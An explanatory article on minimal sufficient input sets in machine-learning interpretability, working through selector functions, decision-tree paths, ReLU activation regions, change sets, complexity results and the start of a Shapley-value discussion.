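# What minimal sufficient inputs reveal about a neural network's reasoning

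## What is a minimal sufficient input?

A minimal sufficient input is a part of a machine-learning model's input that determines the model's decision whatever the rest of the input contains, and that no longer does so if any piece of it is removed. It might be a patch of pixels in a photograph that a model labels, or a few words in a review that a model rates. Researchers look for such parts to explain single decisions by models too large for anyone to follow step by step. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that uses a model to screen submissions. The model rejects a paper, and the author wants to know why. One possible answer is that the paper was longer than ten pages and used a font smaller than 11 points, and that the model rejects every such paper regardless of content.

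The models discussed here are mostly neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units whose connection weights are learned from examples. The definition of sufficiency treats a network as a function f that takes a list of input features and returns a decision, regardless of how the network computes it. A feature is any part of the input that can be changed separately, such as a pixel, a word or a table entry. Sufficiency, in the strict sense, concerns only the decision. Many networks reach that decision by comparing a numerical score with a threshold, so the score can change considerably while the decision stays the same.

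### Completions, sufficient sets and minimal sets

Take an input x and pick a set S of its features. A *completion* is a full input that keeps the features in S at the values they have in x and fills in the others with any allowed values. The set S is *sufficient* if

$$f(z) = f(x)\quad\text{for all completions } z \text{ that agree with } x \text{ on } S.$$

As Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, the complete input passes this test trivially, so a useful explanation also has to be small. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. It is *smallest* if no other sufficient set has fewer features. Every smallest set is minimal, but a minimal set may have more features than a smallest one.

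An example from Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, shows the gap. Their classifier decides on university admissions from four yes/no facts: work experience, first-time application, a pass in the entrance exam, and good grades. It admits an applicant who has all four, and that decision has three minimal sufficient sets. One is {experience, grades}. The others are {experience, first application, exam} and {first application, exam, grades}, which are longer although neither contains a superfluous member. (The introduction to the paper loosely asks for the "smallest" subset, while the formal definition requires only a minimal one.)

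To check that a sufficient set is minimal, we only need to test removing each feature on its own. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because every completion of the larger set is also a completion of the original and so leaves the prediction unchanged. If any smaller subset were sufficient, we could therefore remove some single feature from the full set and still have a sufficient set. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) use this in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* to replace a check of exponentially many subsets with one check per feature.

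Barceló and colleagues argue that shorter sufficient sets are preferable because they reveal more about the decision. For example, with yes/no features, {experience, grades} covers four of the sixteen possible applicants, while each of the three-feature sets covers two.

### A selector with three inputs

We can check all of this by hand with a selector, a function of three binary inputs s, a and b. It outputs a when s = 1 and b when s = 0.

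| s | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input in the bottom row, s = a = b = 1, has output 1. Its three features have eight subsets, and for each subset we can list the completions (written in the order s, a, b) and look up their outputs.

| Features kept at 1 | Completions | Outputs | Sufficient? |
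|---|---|---|---|
| none | all eight | both 0 and 1 | no |
| s | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | no |
| a | 010, 011, 110, 111 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | no |
| b | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | no |
| s, b | 101, 111 | 0, 1 | no |
| s, a | 110, 111 | 1, 1 | yes, minimal |
| a, b | 011, 111 | 1, 1 | yes, minimal |
| s, a, b | 111 | 1 | yes, not minimal |

The set {s, a} matches the obvious explanation of the decision, which is that the switch points to a and a is 1. The set {a, b} is sufficient because both candidates for the output are 1, so the position of the switch makes no difference. The set {s, b} is not sufficient because s = 1 makes the output equal to a, which is free to be 0. The two minimal sets are the same size, so both are also smallest, and preferring the shortest explanation doesn't help us choose between them.

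One remedy is to report all the minimal sets together. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines the "complete reason" for a decision as the disjunction of all its minimal sufficient sets. For the selector, that is "(s and a) or (a and b)", which simplifies to "a, together with s or b". Larger models have longer disjunctions. Shih and colleagues also studied a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from sixteen votes. For one Republican, they counted 30 minimal sets, and the two shortest had nine votes each.

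The answer also depends on which completions are allowed. For neural networks, Refaeli and colleagues restrict them to inputs within a fixed distance of the original. Suppose the selector's completions may differ from 111 in at most one place. Then keeping a leaves 111, 011 and 110, which all have output 1, so a suffices alone. The explanation shrinks from two features to one, although the function and the input are unchanged. *MiSS* (2026), which presents a method for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, accordingly ties its guarantee to the chosen input, feature grouping, perturbation type and threshold, and disclaims causal necessity beyond them.

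### Where the idea comes from

The idea has roots in language processing and in logic. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built a text model with a "generator" that picks words out of a review and an "encoder" that predicts the rating from those words alone. Training penalises wrong predictions, long selections and scattered ones. The selected words, which Lei and colleagues call a rationale, must suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. For a five-star rating for a beer's appearance, the rationale might be the phrase about its "very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The rationale is sufficient only in an approximate sense, because training encourages sufficiency but nobody checks the prediction for every possible way of filling in the other words.

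Work based on formal logic uses a stricter definition. Shih and colleagues converted probabilistic classifiers into equivalent decision diagrams and used these to find what they called prime-implicant explanations. In logic, an implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, and it is prime if no condition can be removed without losing that guarantee. A prime implicant is therefore a minimal sufficient set whose guarantee holds for all completions.

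*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) arrives at the same concept through abduction, which means reasoning back from an observation to hypotheses that would entail it. The method writes the model as a set of constraints and uses a solver to check whether the chosen feature values force the prediction. It applies to any model that can be written this way, and the paper demonstrates it on neural networks. In the paper's toy example, a model takes two integers and outputs 1 if at least one is positive. Given 3 and 2, either number alone guarantees the output, so the decision has two minimal explanations with no feature in common.

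The idea has since acquired several names. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) treats "sufficient reason", "PI-explanation" and "abductive explanation" as synonyms. The "sufficient input subset" in *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) is a looser variant in which a stand-in, such as the average value, replaces the omitted features. Some researchers now ask the same question about a network's internal components. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the search for minimal sufficient inputs to the search for circuits, which are subsets of components that can carry out a given behaviour, and notes that circuits are rarely unique either.

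### Four meanings of "irrelevant"

When an explanation names some features, readers may conclude that the others are irrelevant. Whether they are right depends on what "irrelevant" means. The term was already causing problems in machine learning in 1994, when *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger) examined the definitions of relevance then in use. For sufficient inputs, it has at least four meanings.

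A feature is a *dummy* if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes a dummy as a feature that the model does not reference. Whether a feature is a dummy depends on the whole function, so we can determine it without choosing an input to explain. The selector has no dummies, because flipping s changes the output when a = 1 and b = 0, flipping a changes it whenever s = 1, and flipping b changes it whenever s = 0.

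A feature is *formally irrelevant* to a decision if it belongs to none of that decision's minimal sufficient sets. Huang and colleagues use this definition and justify it by Occam's razor in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). Any sufficient set containing such a feature can be reduced to a minimal one without it, so no explanation needs to mention it. At s = a = b = 1, no input of the selector is formally irrelevant, because {s, a} and {a, b} together contain all three. If b is 0 instead, {a, b} is no longer sufficient, because setting s to 0 would change the output to 0. The only minimal set left is {s, a}, so b is formally irrelevant at that input, although it determines the output for half of all possible inputs.

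Huang and colleagues describe a similar pair of classifiers, each with a feature that is formally irrelevant to a decision. In one, the function uses that feature on other inputs. The other takes a majority vote among three features and always ignores a fourth, which is therefore a dummy. A dummy is formally irrelevant to every decision, and any feature that is formally irrelevant to every decision is a dummy. This is because, if a feature is not a dummy, some two inputs differ only in that feature and receive different outputs, and every sufficient set for either input must contain it.

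An *omitted* input is one outside the chosen explanation. Shih and colleagues describe the features outside a prime-implicant explanation as "irrelevant to the decision", in the sense that they can vary freely as long as the chosen features stay fixed. In the selector, b is irrelevant given {s, a}, and s is irrelevant given {a, b}. But s and b cannot both vary freely, because s = 0 and b = 0 gives 0. Each explanation omits an input, even though the function has no dummy and the decision has no formally irrelevant input. Only a appears in both sets, which makes it *necessary* in the terminology of Huang and colleagues.

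A *task-irrelevant* input is one that should not affect the right answer by human standards. A truth table can't show which inputs are task-irrelevant, because that depends on what the output is for. Lei and colleagues measured something close to this with about a thousand beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about appearance, smell and other aspects. They checked how many of the words their model selected for an aspect fell inside the sentences about it. For appearance, 96% did, compared with 81% for a baseline that used attention weights. But a word outside those sentences may still be useful to the model. The ratings for different aspects of a beer had an average correlation of 63.5%, so praise for the taste is evidence about the smell that a network could use. A feature can therefore be irrelevant to the task and still belong to every minimal sufficient set.

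### The hope and the doubt

People who compute sufficient inputs usually hope that a short one will approximate the network's reasoning, as well as show which changes would leave the answer the same. Lei and colleagues wanted doctors and others who rely on predictions to understand the basis for them. Carter and colleagues describe a rationale as a small set of features whose values "form the basis for the model's decision". *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) goes further and calls such features "the cause" of the decision. The hope has some support, because if nothing outside the set could have changed the answer, then whatever the network did with the rest of the input made no difference to the result. A person can also inspect a set of ten words, but not millions of weights.

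Carter and colleagues say that their rationales do not attempt to summarise the operations inside the model and merely point to the relevant information that it uses. But showing that information is sufficient does not establish that the model uses it. Even when a model is built to predict from a rationale alone, the discarded words can affect the answer by influencing which words are kept. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, point out that the part that selects the words has processed the whole text, and that its selection can carry a hidden message to the part that predicts.

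The definition of a sufficient set refers only to inputs and outputs, so two programs that compute the same function have the same sufficient sets, however differently they work inside. One program for the selector tests s first and then returns a or b. Another compares a with b, returns their common value if they are equal, and reads s only if they differ. At s = a = b = 1, the set {a, b} contains every input the second program read. For the first program, the set omits s, which determined the branch taken, and includes b, which the program never read.

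## How can an input change the path without changing the answer?

The selector program that tests s first is a small decision tree. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the branch that matches the result until it reaches a leaf, which holds the decision. The tests an input goes through make up its decision path. If we start from s = a = b = 1 and change s to 0, the path ends at a different leaf, which also gives 1.

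Every decision path gives a sufficient set, since any input with the same values for the tested features ends at the same leaf. This is a large part of the appeal of trees. The statistician Leo Breiman gave them "an A+" for interpretability in 2001, and people still commonly offer the path as the explanation of a tree's decision. But a sufficient set need not be minimal. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) found that paths often contain tests that aren't needed to guarantee the decision.

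### Tests that the answer doesn't need

Their simplest example is a tree from a textbook by Zhi-Hua Zhou, which labels points on a plane as crosses or circles. The tree tests whether y is above 0.73 and, if so, outputs "cross". Otherwise it tests whether x is above 0.64, and outputs "cross" if it is and "circle" if it isn't. A point with x = 0.8 and y = 0.5 goes through both tests. But x = 0.8 guarantees a cross by itself, because a higher y would have produced a cross too. The test on y is therefore redundant for this decision. (The paper's appendix names x as the irrelevant feature, which looks like a slip. With y fixed at 0.5, x still decides between cross and circle, and the main text has the two features the right way round.)

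Deleting the test on y wouldn't improve this tree, because the tree classifies a point with x = 0.3 and y = 0.9 as a cross only because of that test. A tree with no unnecessary nodes can still have paths with more tests than are needed to explain their decisions.

For some functions, every correct decision tree has a path that tests more features than are needed to explain the answer. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* for the function that outputs 1 if at least one of m yes/no features is 1. The tree must start by testing some feature. If that feature is 1, the answer is 1 and the tree can stop. If it is 0, the tree must test one of the remaining features, and so on. Whatever the order, one path tests all m features and finds a 1 only at the last. For the input on that path, the last feature is a sufficient set on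 its own, so the path is m times as long as the explanation, however large m is.

To measure how common redundancy is, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI (limited to trees six levels deep) and ITI (Incremental Tree Induction). They counted a path as redundant if at least one of its features could be dropped and the rest would still be sufficient. They also calculated the share of all possible inputs that follow a redundant path. The table gives the averages and the results for four of the datasets.

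| Dataset | Interpretable AI: redundant paths | Interpretable AI: inputs affected | ITI: redundant paths | ITI: inputs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 33% of 42 | 25% | 75% of 255 | 91% |
| car | 86% of 22 | 89% | 65% of 29 | 41% |
| spambase | 37% of 32 | 12% | 76% of 72 | 98% |
| letter | 1% of 64 | 0% | 6% of 2,429 | 7% |
| Average | 32.1% | 20.1% | 46.9% | 37.7% |

(The 2022 paper repeats the averages, but its table for ITI reproduces the Interpretable AI figures, so the ITI columns here come from the 2020 paper.)

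Redundancy depends a lot on the dataset. The figures for affected inputs count every combination of feature values equally, including combinations that never occur in real data, so they don't measure how often a user would see a redundant path. In the trees for the adult dataset, about a quarter of the features on each redundant path were unnecessary on average.

Deeper trees have more features that can be dropped without changing the answer. In an ITI tree for a thyroid dataset, Izza and colleagues found a 40-step path whose minimal sufficient sets have only five or six features. The gap is partly due to ITI being able to test the same feature several times along a path.

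### A path and the sets that don't match it

Even trees deliberately kept small can have many redundant paths. Izza and colleagues also examined published "optimal sparse" trees, which come from algorithms that search for the best small tree instead of growing one greedily. Between 55% and 75% of the paths in these trees were redundant. One of the trees, for tic-tac-toe, is a running example in the paper and is small enough to work through.

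The tree predicts a class, 1 or 0, from five yes/no features that record whether there is an x in a given square: the centre (feature 1), top left (2), bottom right (3), bottom left (4) and top right (5). It tests the centre at the root and outputs 1 if it finds an x. If not, it tests the top left, and if there is no x there, the bottom right. If both squares lack an x, the output is 0. Otherwise the tree goes on to the bottom left and, if necessary, the top right, and outputs 1 if it finds an x in either. Written as a formula, with ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the tree computes

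$$f = x_1 \lor \big((x_2 \lor x_3) \land (x_4 \lor x_5)\big).$$

On a board with an x in all four corners and none in the centre, the path tests features 1, 2 and 4 and ends at a leaf with output 1. The set {2, 4} is sufficient. An input reaches a leaf with output 0 only if there is no x in the centre and either features 2 and 3 are both 0 or features 4 and 5 are both 0. Keeping feature 2 at 1 rules out the first case and keeping feature 4 at 1 rules out the second, whatever is in the centre. In general, a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values blocks every path to a different answer. The algorithms in the paper therefore go through the features on a path and drop each one unless dropping it would open a path to a different answer, which takes a fraction of a second for most trees.

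Features 3 and 5 also block these leaves, so {3, 5} is another minimal sufficient set for this board, although the path tests neither feature. The paper lists only {2, 4} and {3, 5} for this input, but the formula shows that {2, 5} and {3, 4} are minimal sufficient sets too. Feature 1 is in none of the four sets, so it is formally irrelevant to the decision. Yet the tree tests it first, and an x in the centre would shorten the path from three tests to one.

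The set {3, 5} leaves the other three features free to vary. If we keep features 3 and 5 at 1, all eight completions have output 1.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 4 | Features tested on the path | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tree has five leaves with output 1, and the completions reach all of them. So {3, 5} determines the answer but rules out none of the paths that lead to it. The path in the top row tests both members of the set and three features that are unnecessary for the decision, while the path in the bottom row tests neither member.

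Izza and colleagues call an explanation *path-restricted* if it may contain only features that the path tests, and *path-unrestricted* if it may contain any feature of the input. For the board with four x's in the corners, {2, 4} is path-restricted, while the other three sets are only path-unrestricted.

In their 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues consider only path-restricted explanations. They argue that {3, 5} gives little insight into why the prediction is 1 for the inputs that follow this path. For example, a board with an x only in the top left and bottom left follows the same path, but its features 3 and 5 are both 0. The set {2, 4} explains the decision for every input on the path. This is a good reason for the restriction if we want to describe that part of the tree, but {3, 5} is as valid as {2, 4} if we want to know what guarantees the answer for this particular board. The restriction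 also stops an explanation only from naming untested features. It doesn't require the explanation to include every tested feature, and {2, 4} still leaves out the centre.

A minimal sufficient set can also differ from the path in a tree with no redundancy. Izza and colleagues show that a tree avoids redundancy only if the conditions on each of its paths form a minimal sufficient set, and they argue that trees learned from data will very rarely meet this standard. The selector's tree meets it, because each of its four paths tests s and then either a or b, and both tests are always needed. Yet at s = a = b = 1, {a, b} is a minimal sufficient set, and no path in the tree tests both a and b. The 2020 paper by Izza and colleagues has a similar example with four features, in which the path tests only features 1 and 3 but the larger set {2, 3, 4} is also a minimal sufficient set.

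### The selector as a neural network

A neural network has no branches in the ordinary sense, because it runs every unit on every input. What varies is which units contribute anything. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a unit adds up its inputs with certain weights, adds a constant, and passes the total on if it is positive. If the total is negative or zero, the unit outputs 0:

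$$\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

A unit is *active* on an input if its total is positive, and inactive otherwise. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) uses the term *activation pattern* for the record of which units are active on an input. This pattern is the closest thing a ReLU network has to a decision path.

We can build the selector from two such units:

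$$f(s, a, b) = \mathrm{relu}(a + s - 1) + \mathrm{relu}(b - s).$$

Let's call them the a-unit and the b-unit. When s = 1, the a-unit outputs a, and the b-unit outputs 0 because b − 1 is never positive. When s = 0, the a-unit outputs 0 and the b-unit outputs b. So the sum matches the selector's truth table on all eight yes/no inputs.

The network also accepts values of s between 0 and 1, which the truth table doesn't include, so we can see what happens as s changes. When a = b = 1, the a-unit outputs s and the b-unit outputs 1 − s.

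| s | a-unit | b-unit | Output | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | b-unit |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | both |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | both |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | both |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | a-unit |

The output is exactly 1 throughout, but the whole contribution has moved from one hidden unit to the other. Someone who watched only the output would conclude that s does nothing here, even though it controls both hidden units.

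The same truth table can also come from a network in which s has no such role when a and b agree. Consider

$$g(s, a, b) = \mathrm{relu}(a + b - 1) + \mathrm{relu}(a - b + s - 1) + \mathrm{relu}(b - a - s).$$

On the eight yes/no inputs, g gives the same outputs as f. But at a = b = 1, g's entire output comes from the term relu(a + b − 1), and the other two terms are 0 for every s from 0 to 1, so changing s doesn't change the activation pattern. g corresponds to the selector program that compares a with b first. Since f and g have the same sufficient sets on yes/no inputs, we can't tell from the sufficiency of {a, b} whether s changes the path.

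### Why this is hard to trace in a large network

It is easy to find the activation pattern for one input, because we only need to run the network and note which units are active. The difficulty lies in finding out how the pattern depends on the omitted inputs, since that means considering the patterns of all the completions. A network with n hidden ReLUs has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns. The selector network has four, while a network with 100 hidden units has about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Some patterns never occur. If one unit is active only when x is above 1 and another only when x is below 0, no input can activate both. But to rule out such patterns, we have to check whether the conditions on the units are compatible, and large networks leave far too many combinations to check one by one. (Pruning a network down to the units that seem to matter for one input gives a candidate path more cheaply.)

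We can make the comparison with trees exact. Once we fix which first-layer units are active, each first-layer unit outputs either 0 or a weighted sum of the input features. The total inside each second-layer unit is then also a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant, and comparing that total with zero tells us whether the unit is active. We can repeat this layer by layer until we know which units are active throughout the network, at which point the output is a single linear formula. If we write each comparison as a node and each formula as a leaf, the result is a decision tree.

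Aytekin described this correspondence in 2022, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree that matches its output on every input. It also acknowledges that finding and storing all the pieces is a challenge. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), each activation pattern determines one path, and the leaf at its end holds the network's linear formula for that pattern.

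For the selector network, the tree has two tests and four leaves.

| Is a + s above 1? | Is b above s? | Active units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both | a + b − 1 |
| yes | no | a-unit | a + s − 1 |
| no | yes | b-unit | b − s |
| no | no | neither | 0 |

Each unit added to a network can split every leaf of the tree in two, so the tree can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) works in the other direction, using networks to represent trees. In its variant of the ReLU network, M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so 30 units can represent more than a billion leaves. A network can represent many cases with few units because the cases share those units, whereas a tree needs a separate leaf for each case.

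The translated tree is also less readable than an ordinary one. Its tests are *oblique*, meaning that each compares a weighted sum of several features, rather than a single feature, with a threshold. In the selector's translated tree, both tests involve s and together they cover all three features, so every path uses s, a and b. The hand-written tree doesn't test b when s = 1, so a path-restricted explanation can't include b in that case. For the translated tree, the restriction excludes nothing. The same is true of any network whose first-layer units put some weight on every input feature, as they usually do in a fully connected network. Translating such a network into a tree records the route exactly but doesn't narrow down which inputs mattered.

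### What the analysis of a single region can tell us

The inputs that share an activation pattern form a *linear region*, in which the network computes a single linear formula. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) explains that successive layers divide the input space into smaller and smaller convex polyhedra, which are flat-sided shapes without dents. Inside a region, each feature's weight in the formula is exactly how much the output changes per unit increase in that feature. Lee and Jaakkola make the same point using gradients, which are constant within each region.

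This makes sufficiency easy to check, provided that all the allowed completions stay in one region. Suppose the network's score there is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, with weight wᵢ on feature i, and the decision is 1 when the score is above a threshold t. Let each omitted feature move by at most ε from its original value. The score falls furthest when every omitted feature moves in the unhelpful direction, so the set S is sufficient exactly when

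$$\varepsilon \sum_{i \notin S} |w_i| \;<\; \text{score} - t.$$

We can find a smallest sufficient set by keeping features in order of absolute weight, largest first, until the inequality holds, so we don't need to search through subsets.

Suppose the selector network has a threshold of 0.5, and the input is s = 0.5, a = b = 1, with ε = 0.2. Both units are active throughout this neighbourhood, so the score is a + b − 1, and the weights on s, a and b are 0, 1 and 1. Even if all three features vary, the score falls by at most 0.4, from 1 to 0.6. The decision can't change, so the empty set is sufficient. This result is correct for a small neighbourhood, but it isn't evidence that the network ignores its inputs.

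The weight of 0 on s is just as easy to misread, because s affects every hidden unit in the network. Raising s by 0.1 increases the a-unit's output by 0.1 and reduces the b-unit's output by the same amount. The two changes cancel when we add the outputs, so s doesn't appear in the formula for the region. We can see its effect only by looking at the units separately.

We also can't rely on one region's formula to predict the output across a boundary. At s = a = b = 1, the b-unit is inactive and the formula is a + s − 1. This formula gives 0 at s = 0, but the true output is 1, because the b-unit becomes active as soon as s drops below 1. To prove that {a, b} is sufficient for every s from 0 to 1, we have to cover three activation patterns, and no single formula is enough. We can do this by hand with three inputs, but in a large network the completions of a small sufficient set may be spread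 over an enormous number of regions.

An input with a weight of 0 in one region may also have a nonzero weight in the next. At s = 0.5 and a = b = 1, changing s alone does not affect the output. But if we also lower b to 0, the b-unit is inactive for every s from 0 to 1, and the output equals s.

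## How can one tell whether an omitted input matters?

Changing one input at a time to see whether the answer changes can miss inputs that matter. For the selector at s = a = b = 1, setting s to 0 makes the output b, which is still 1. Setting b to 0 instead leaves the output equal to a, which is also 1. Only a changes the output by itself, but a = 1 does not guarantee the answer, because setting both s and b to 0 makes the output 0.

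To find this out, we have to test combinations.

| Changed to 0 | Resulting input (s, a, b) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 111 | 1 |
| s | 011 | 1 |
| b | 110 | 1 |
| a | 101 | 0 |
| s and a | 001 | 1 |
| s and b | 010 | 0 |
| a and b | 100 | 0 |
| all three | 000 | 0 |

Changing more inputs doesn't always make the output more likely to flip. Setting a to 0 flips the output, but setting s to 0 as well flips it back, because the selector then returns b instead of a.

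With n yes/no features there are 2ⁿ combinations. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so there are 784 tests of single features, 306,936 tests of pairs, and about 10²³⁶ tests of all combinations. Stopping at pairs can miss features that matter. For example, a function might output 1 if at least one of m features is 1. When all m are 1, the output becomes 0 only if all of them change together, so even a test that changes m − 1 of them finds no effect.

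### Change sets

A *change set* is a minimal set of features that we can alter to flip the decision while keeping the rest at their observed values. Researchers also call it a contrastive explanation, because it answers "why not something else?". In the example of the journal that screens papers by machine, Barceló and colleagues imagine telling the author that a better motivation and at least two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance.

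At s = a = b = 1, the selector has two change sets, {a} and {s, b}. Changing {a, b} can also flip the output, but that set isn't minimal because changing a alone is enough.

We can calculate the minimal sufficient sets from these. A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. A hitting set for {a} and {s, b} must therefore include a and either s or b. The minimal hitting sets are {a, s} and {a, b}, which are the selector's two minimal sufficient sets.

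If we keep a set S of features fixed, the answer can change only if some change set lies entirely among the features we left free. So S is sufficient exactly when it contains a member of every change set, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the change sets. The reverse also holds, so the minimal change sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets. For example, if the minimal sufficient sets are {s, a} and {a, b}, the minimal change sets are {a} and {s, b}. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this duality for machine-learning models. It goes back to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

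For a decision tree, we can find the change sets from its leaves. For each leaf with a different answer from the input's, we list the features whose values would have to change for the input to reach it, and then discard any list that contains another. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that this takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the selector's tree, one leaf with output 0 requires s = 1 and a = 0, which gives {a}. The other requires s = 0 and b = 0, which gives {s, b}.

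The same method applies to the tic-tac-toe board with an x in every corner and none in the centre. The board's change sets are {2, 3} and {4, 5}, and taking one feature from each gives the four minimal sufficient sets found earlier.

Finding change sets is harder for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether at most k changes can flip the output is NP-complete for ReLU networks, while it takes polynomial time for decision trees. A problem is in NP if we can quickly check a proposed solution. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and every known method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case. Finding a smallest hitting set is also NP-hard. Even so, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that collecting change sets and then solving for a hitting set is often more efficient than searching for a smallest sufficient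 set directly. Even an incomplete collection is useful, because every sufficient set must include at least one input from each change set found so far.

### Necessary and relevant inputs

A *necessary* feature belongs to every minimal sufficient set for a decision. A *relevant* feature belongs to at least one, and a formally irrelevant feature belongs to none. For the selector at s = a = b = 1, all three features are relevant but only a is necessary.

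Huang and colleagues show that a feature is necessary exactly when all the other features together are not sufficient. For a yes/no feature, we can check this with the test we started with, by flipping the feature and seeing whether the answer changes. Testing inputs one at a time therefore correctly identifies the necessary ones, but an input that isn't necessary can still be relevant.

Whether an omitted input matters depends on the effect of changing it together with other inputs. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that, by the duality, a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some change set. We can therefore show that an omitted input is relevant by finding one change set that contains it, but to show that it is irrelevant, we have to rule out every change set that might contain it.

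One can also prove that a feature is relevant by finding a sufficient set that contains it and stops being sufficient when it is removed, as Huang and colleagues do. Every minimal sufficient set inside that one must then contain the feature. For s, the set {s, a} works. The full set {s, a, b} doesn't, because removing s leaves {a, b}, which is still sufficient.

How hard it is to find such a set depends on the type of model.

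| Model | Deciding whether a feature is relevant |
|---|---|
| Decision trees | Polynomial time |
| Naive Bayes classifiers | In NP |
| Monotonic classifiers | NP-complete |
| Free binary decision diagrams (like trees, but branches can rejoin) | NP-complete |
| Formulas that join "and" clauses with "or" | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Random forests, boosted trees, neural networks | In Σ₂ᵖ |

The class Σ₂ᵖ lies one level above NP. Even given the right set of features, we must still check a claim about all of its completions, and for ReLU networks that check is coNP-hard. Huang and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the difficulty for neural networks. But we can turn a formula made of "and" clauses joined by "or" into a ReLU network with one hidden unit per clause, so the hardness result for such formulas also applies to networks with binary inputs.

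These are worst-case results, and some models have structure that makes sufficiency easier to check. A *monotonic* classifier never lowers its answer when a feature increases. To test whether a set is sufficient, we can put all the free features at their lowest values and then at their highest. If the class is the same both times, it is the same for every completion. Huang and colleagues combine this check with a logic solver that proposes sets to try and uses each failure to rule out others. In their worked example, which is the majority vote mentioned earlier with its ignored fourth feature, it takes two proposals to confirm that the first feature is relevant and five to confirm that the fourth is irrelevant. The shortcut isn't available for the selector, because raising s from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0 when a = 0 and b = 1.

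### How many minimal sets can one decision have?

If we could list all the minimal sufficient sets, we could check whether an omitted input appears in any of them. But the list can be very long. When all three voters in a majority vote say yes, any two of them form a minimal sufficient set, so there are three sets. When 21 voters all say yes, any 11 form one, so there are 352,716. This is the most that any decision with 21 features can have, because no minimal set contains another, and Sperner's theorem limits the number of such sets.

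A short list of change sets can produce a long list of minimal sufficient sets. Suppose a function has 40 yes/no features arranged in 20 pairs, and outputs 1 if every pair contains at least one 1. On the input where all the features are 1, the change sets are the 20 pairs. A minimal sufficient set takes one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ of them, or just over a million. Here it makes much more sense to report the change sets.

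Some minimal sets appear only because the analysis allows completions that can't occur. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant or superfluous explanations. Suppose that the selector's a and b are always equal in practice. Then a = 1 guarantees the output by itself, and so does b = 1. The sets {s, a} and {a, b} each contain an unnecessary feature, and s is irrelevant because the selector returns the same value whatever s is. Cooper and Amgoud discard redundant explanations by comparing their *coverage*, the set of inputs that each one explains. Here {a} and {b} cover the same inputs, so only one of them needs to be reported.

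### Sharing out the credit

Many researchers give each feature a score instead of listing sets. The best-known scores use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players, and the method considers every combination of them, so it seems to avoid the failure of one-at-a-time tests.

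Let v(S) be the average output over all completions that keep the features in S at their observed values. The Shapley value of feature i, out of n features, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

We reveal the features one at a time in a random order and record how much the average output changes when we reveal feature i. The Shapley value of i is the mean of that change over all orders. With three features, the cases where we reveal i first and last have weight 1/3 each. If we reveal i second, either of the other two features can come before it, and each of those cases has weight 1/6.

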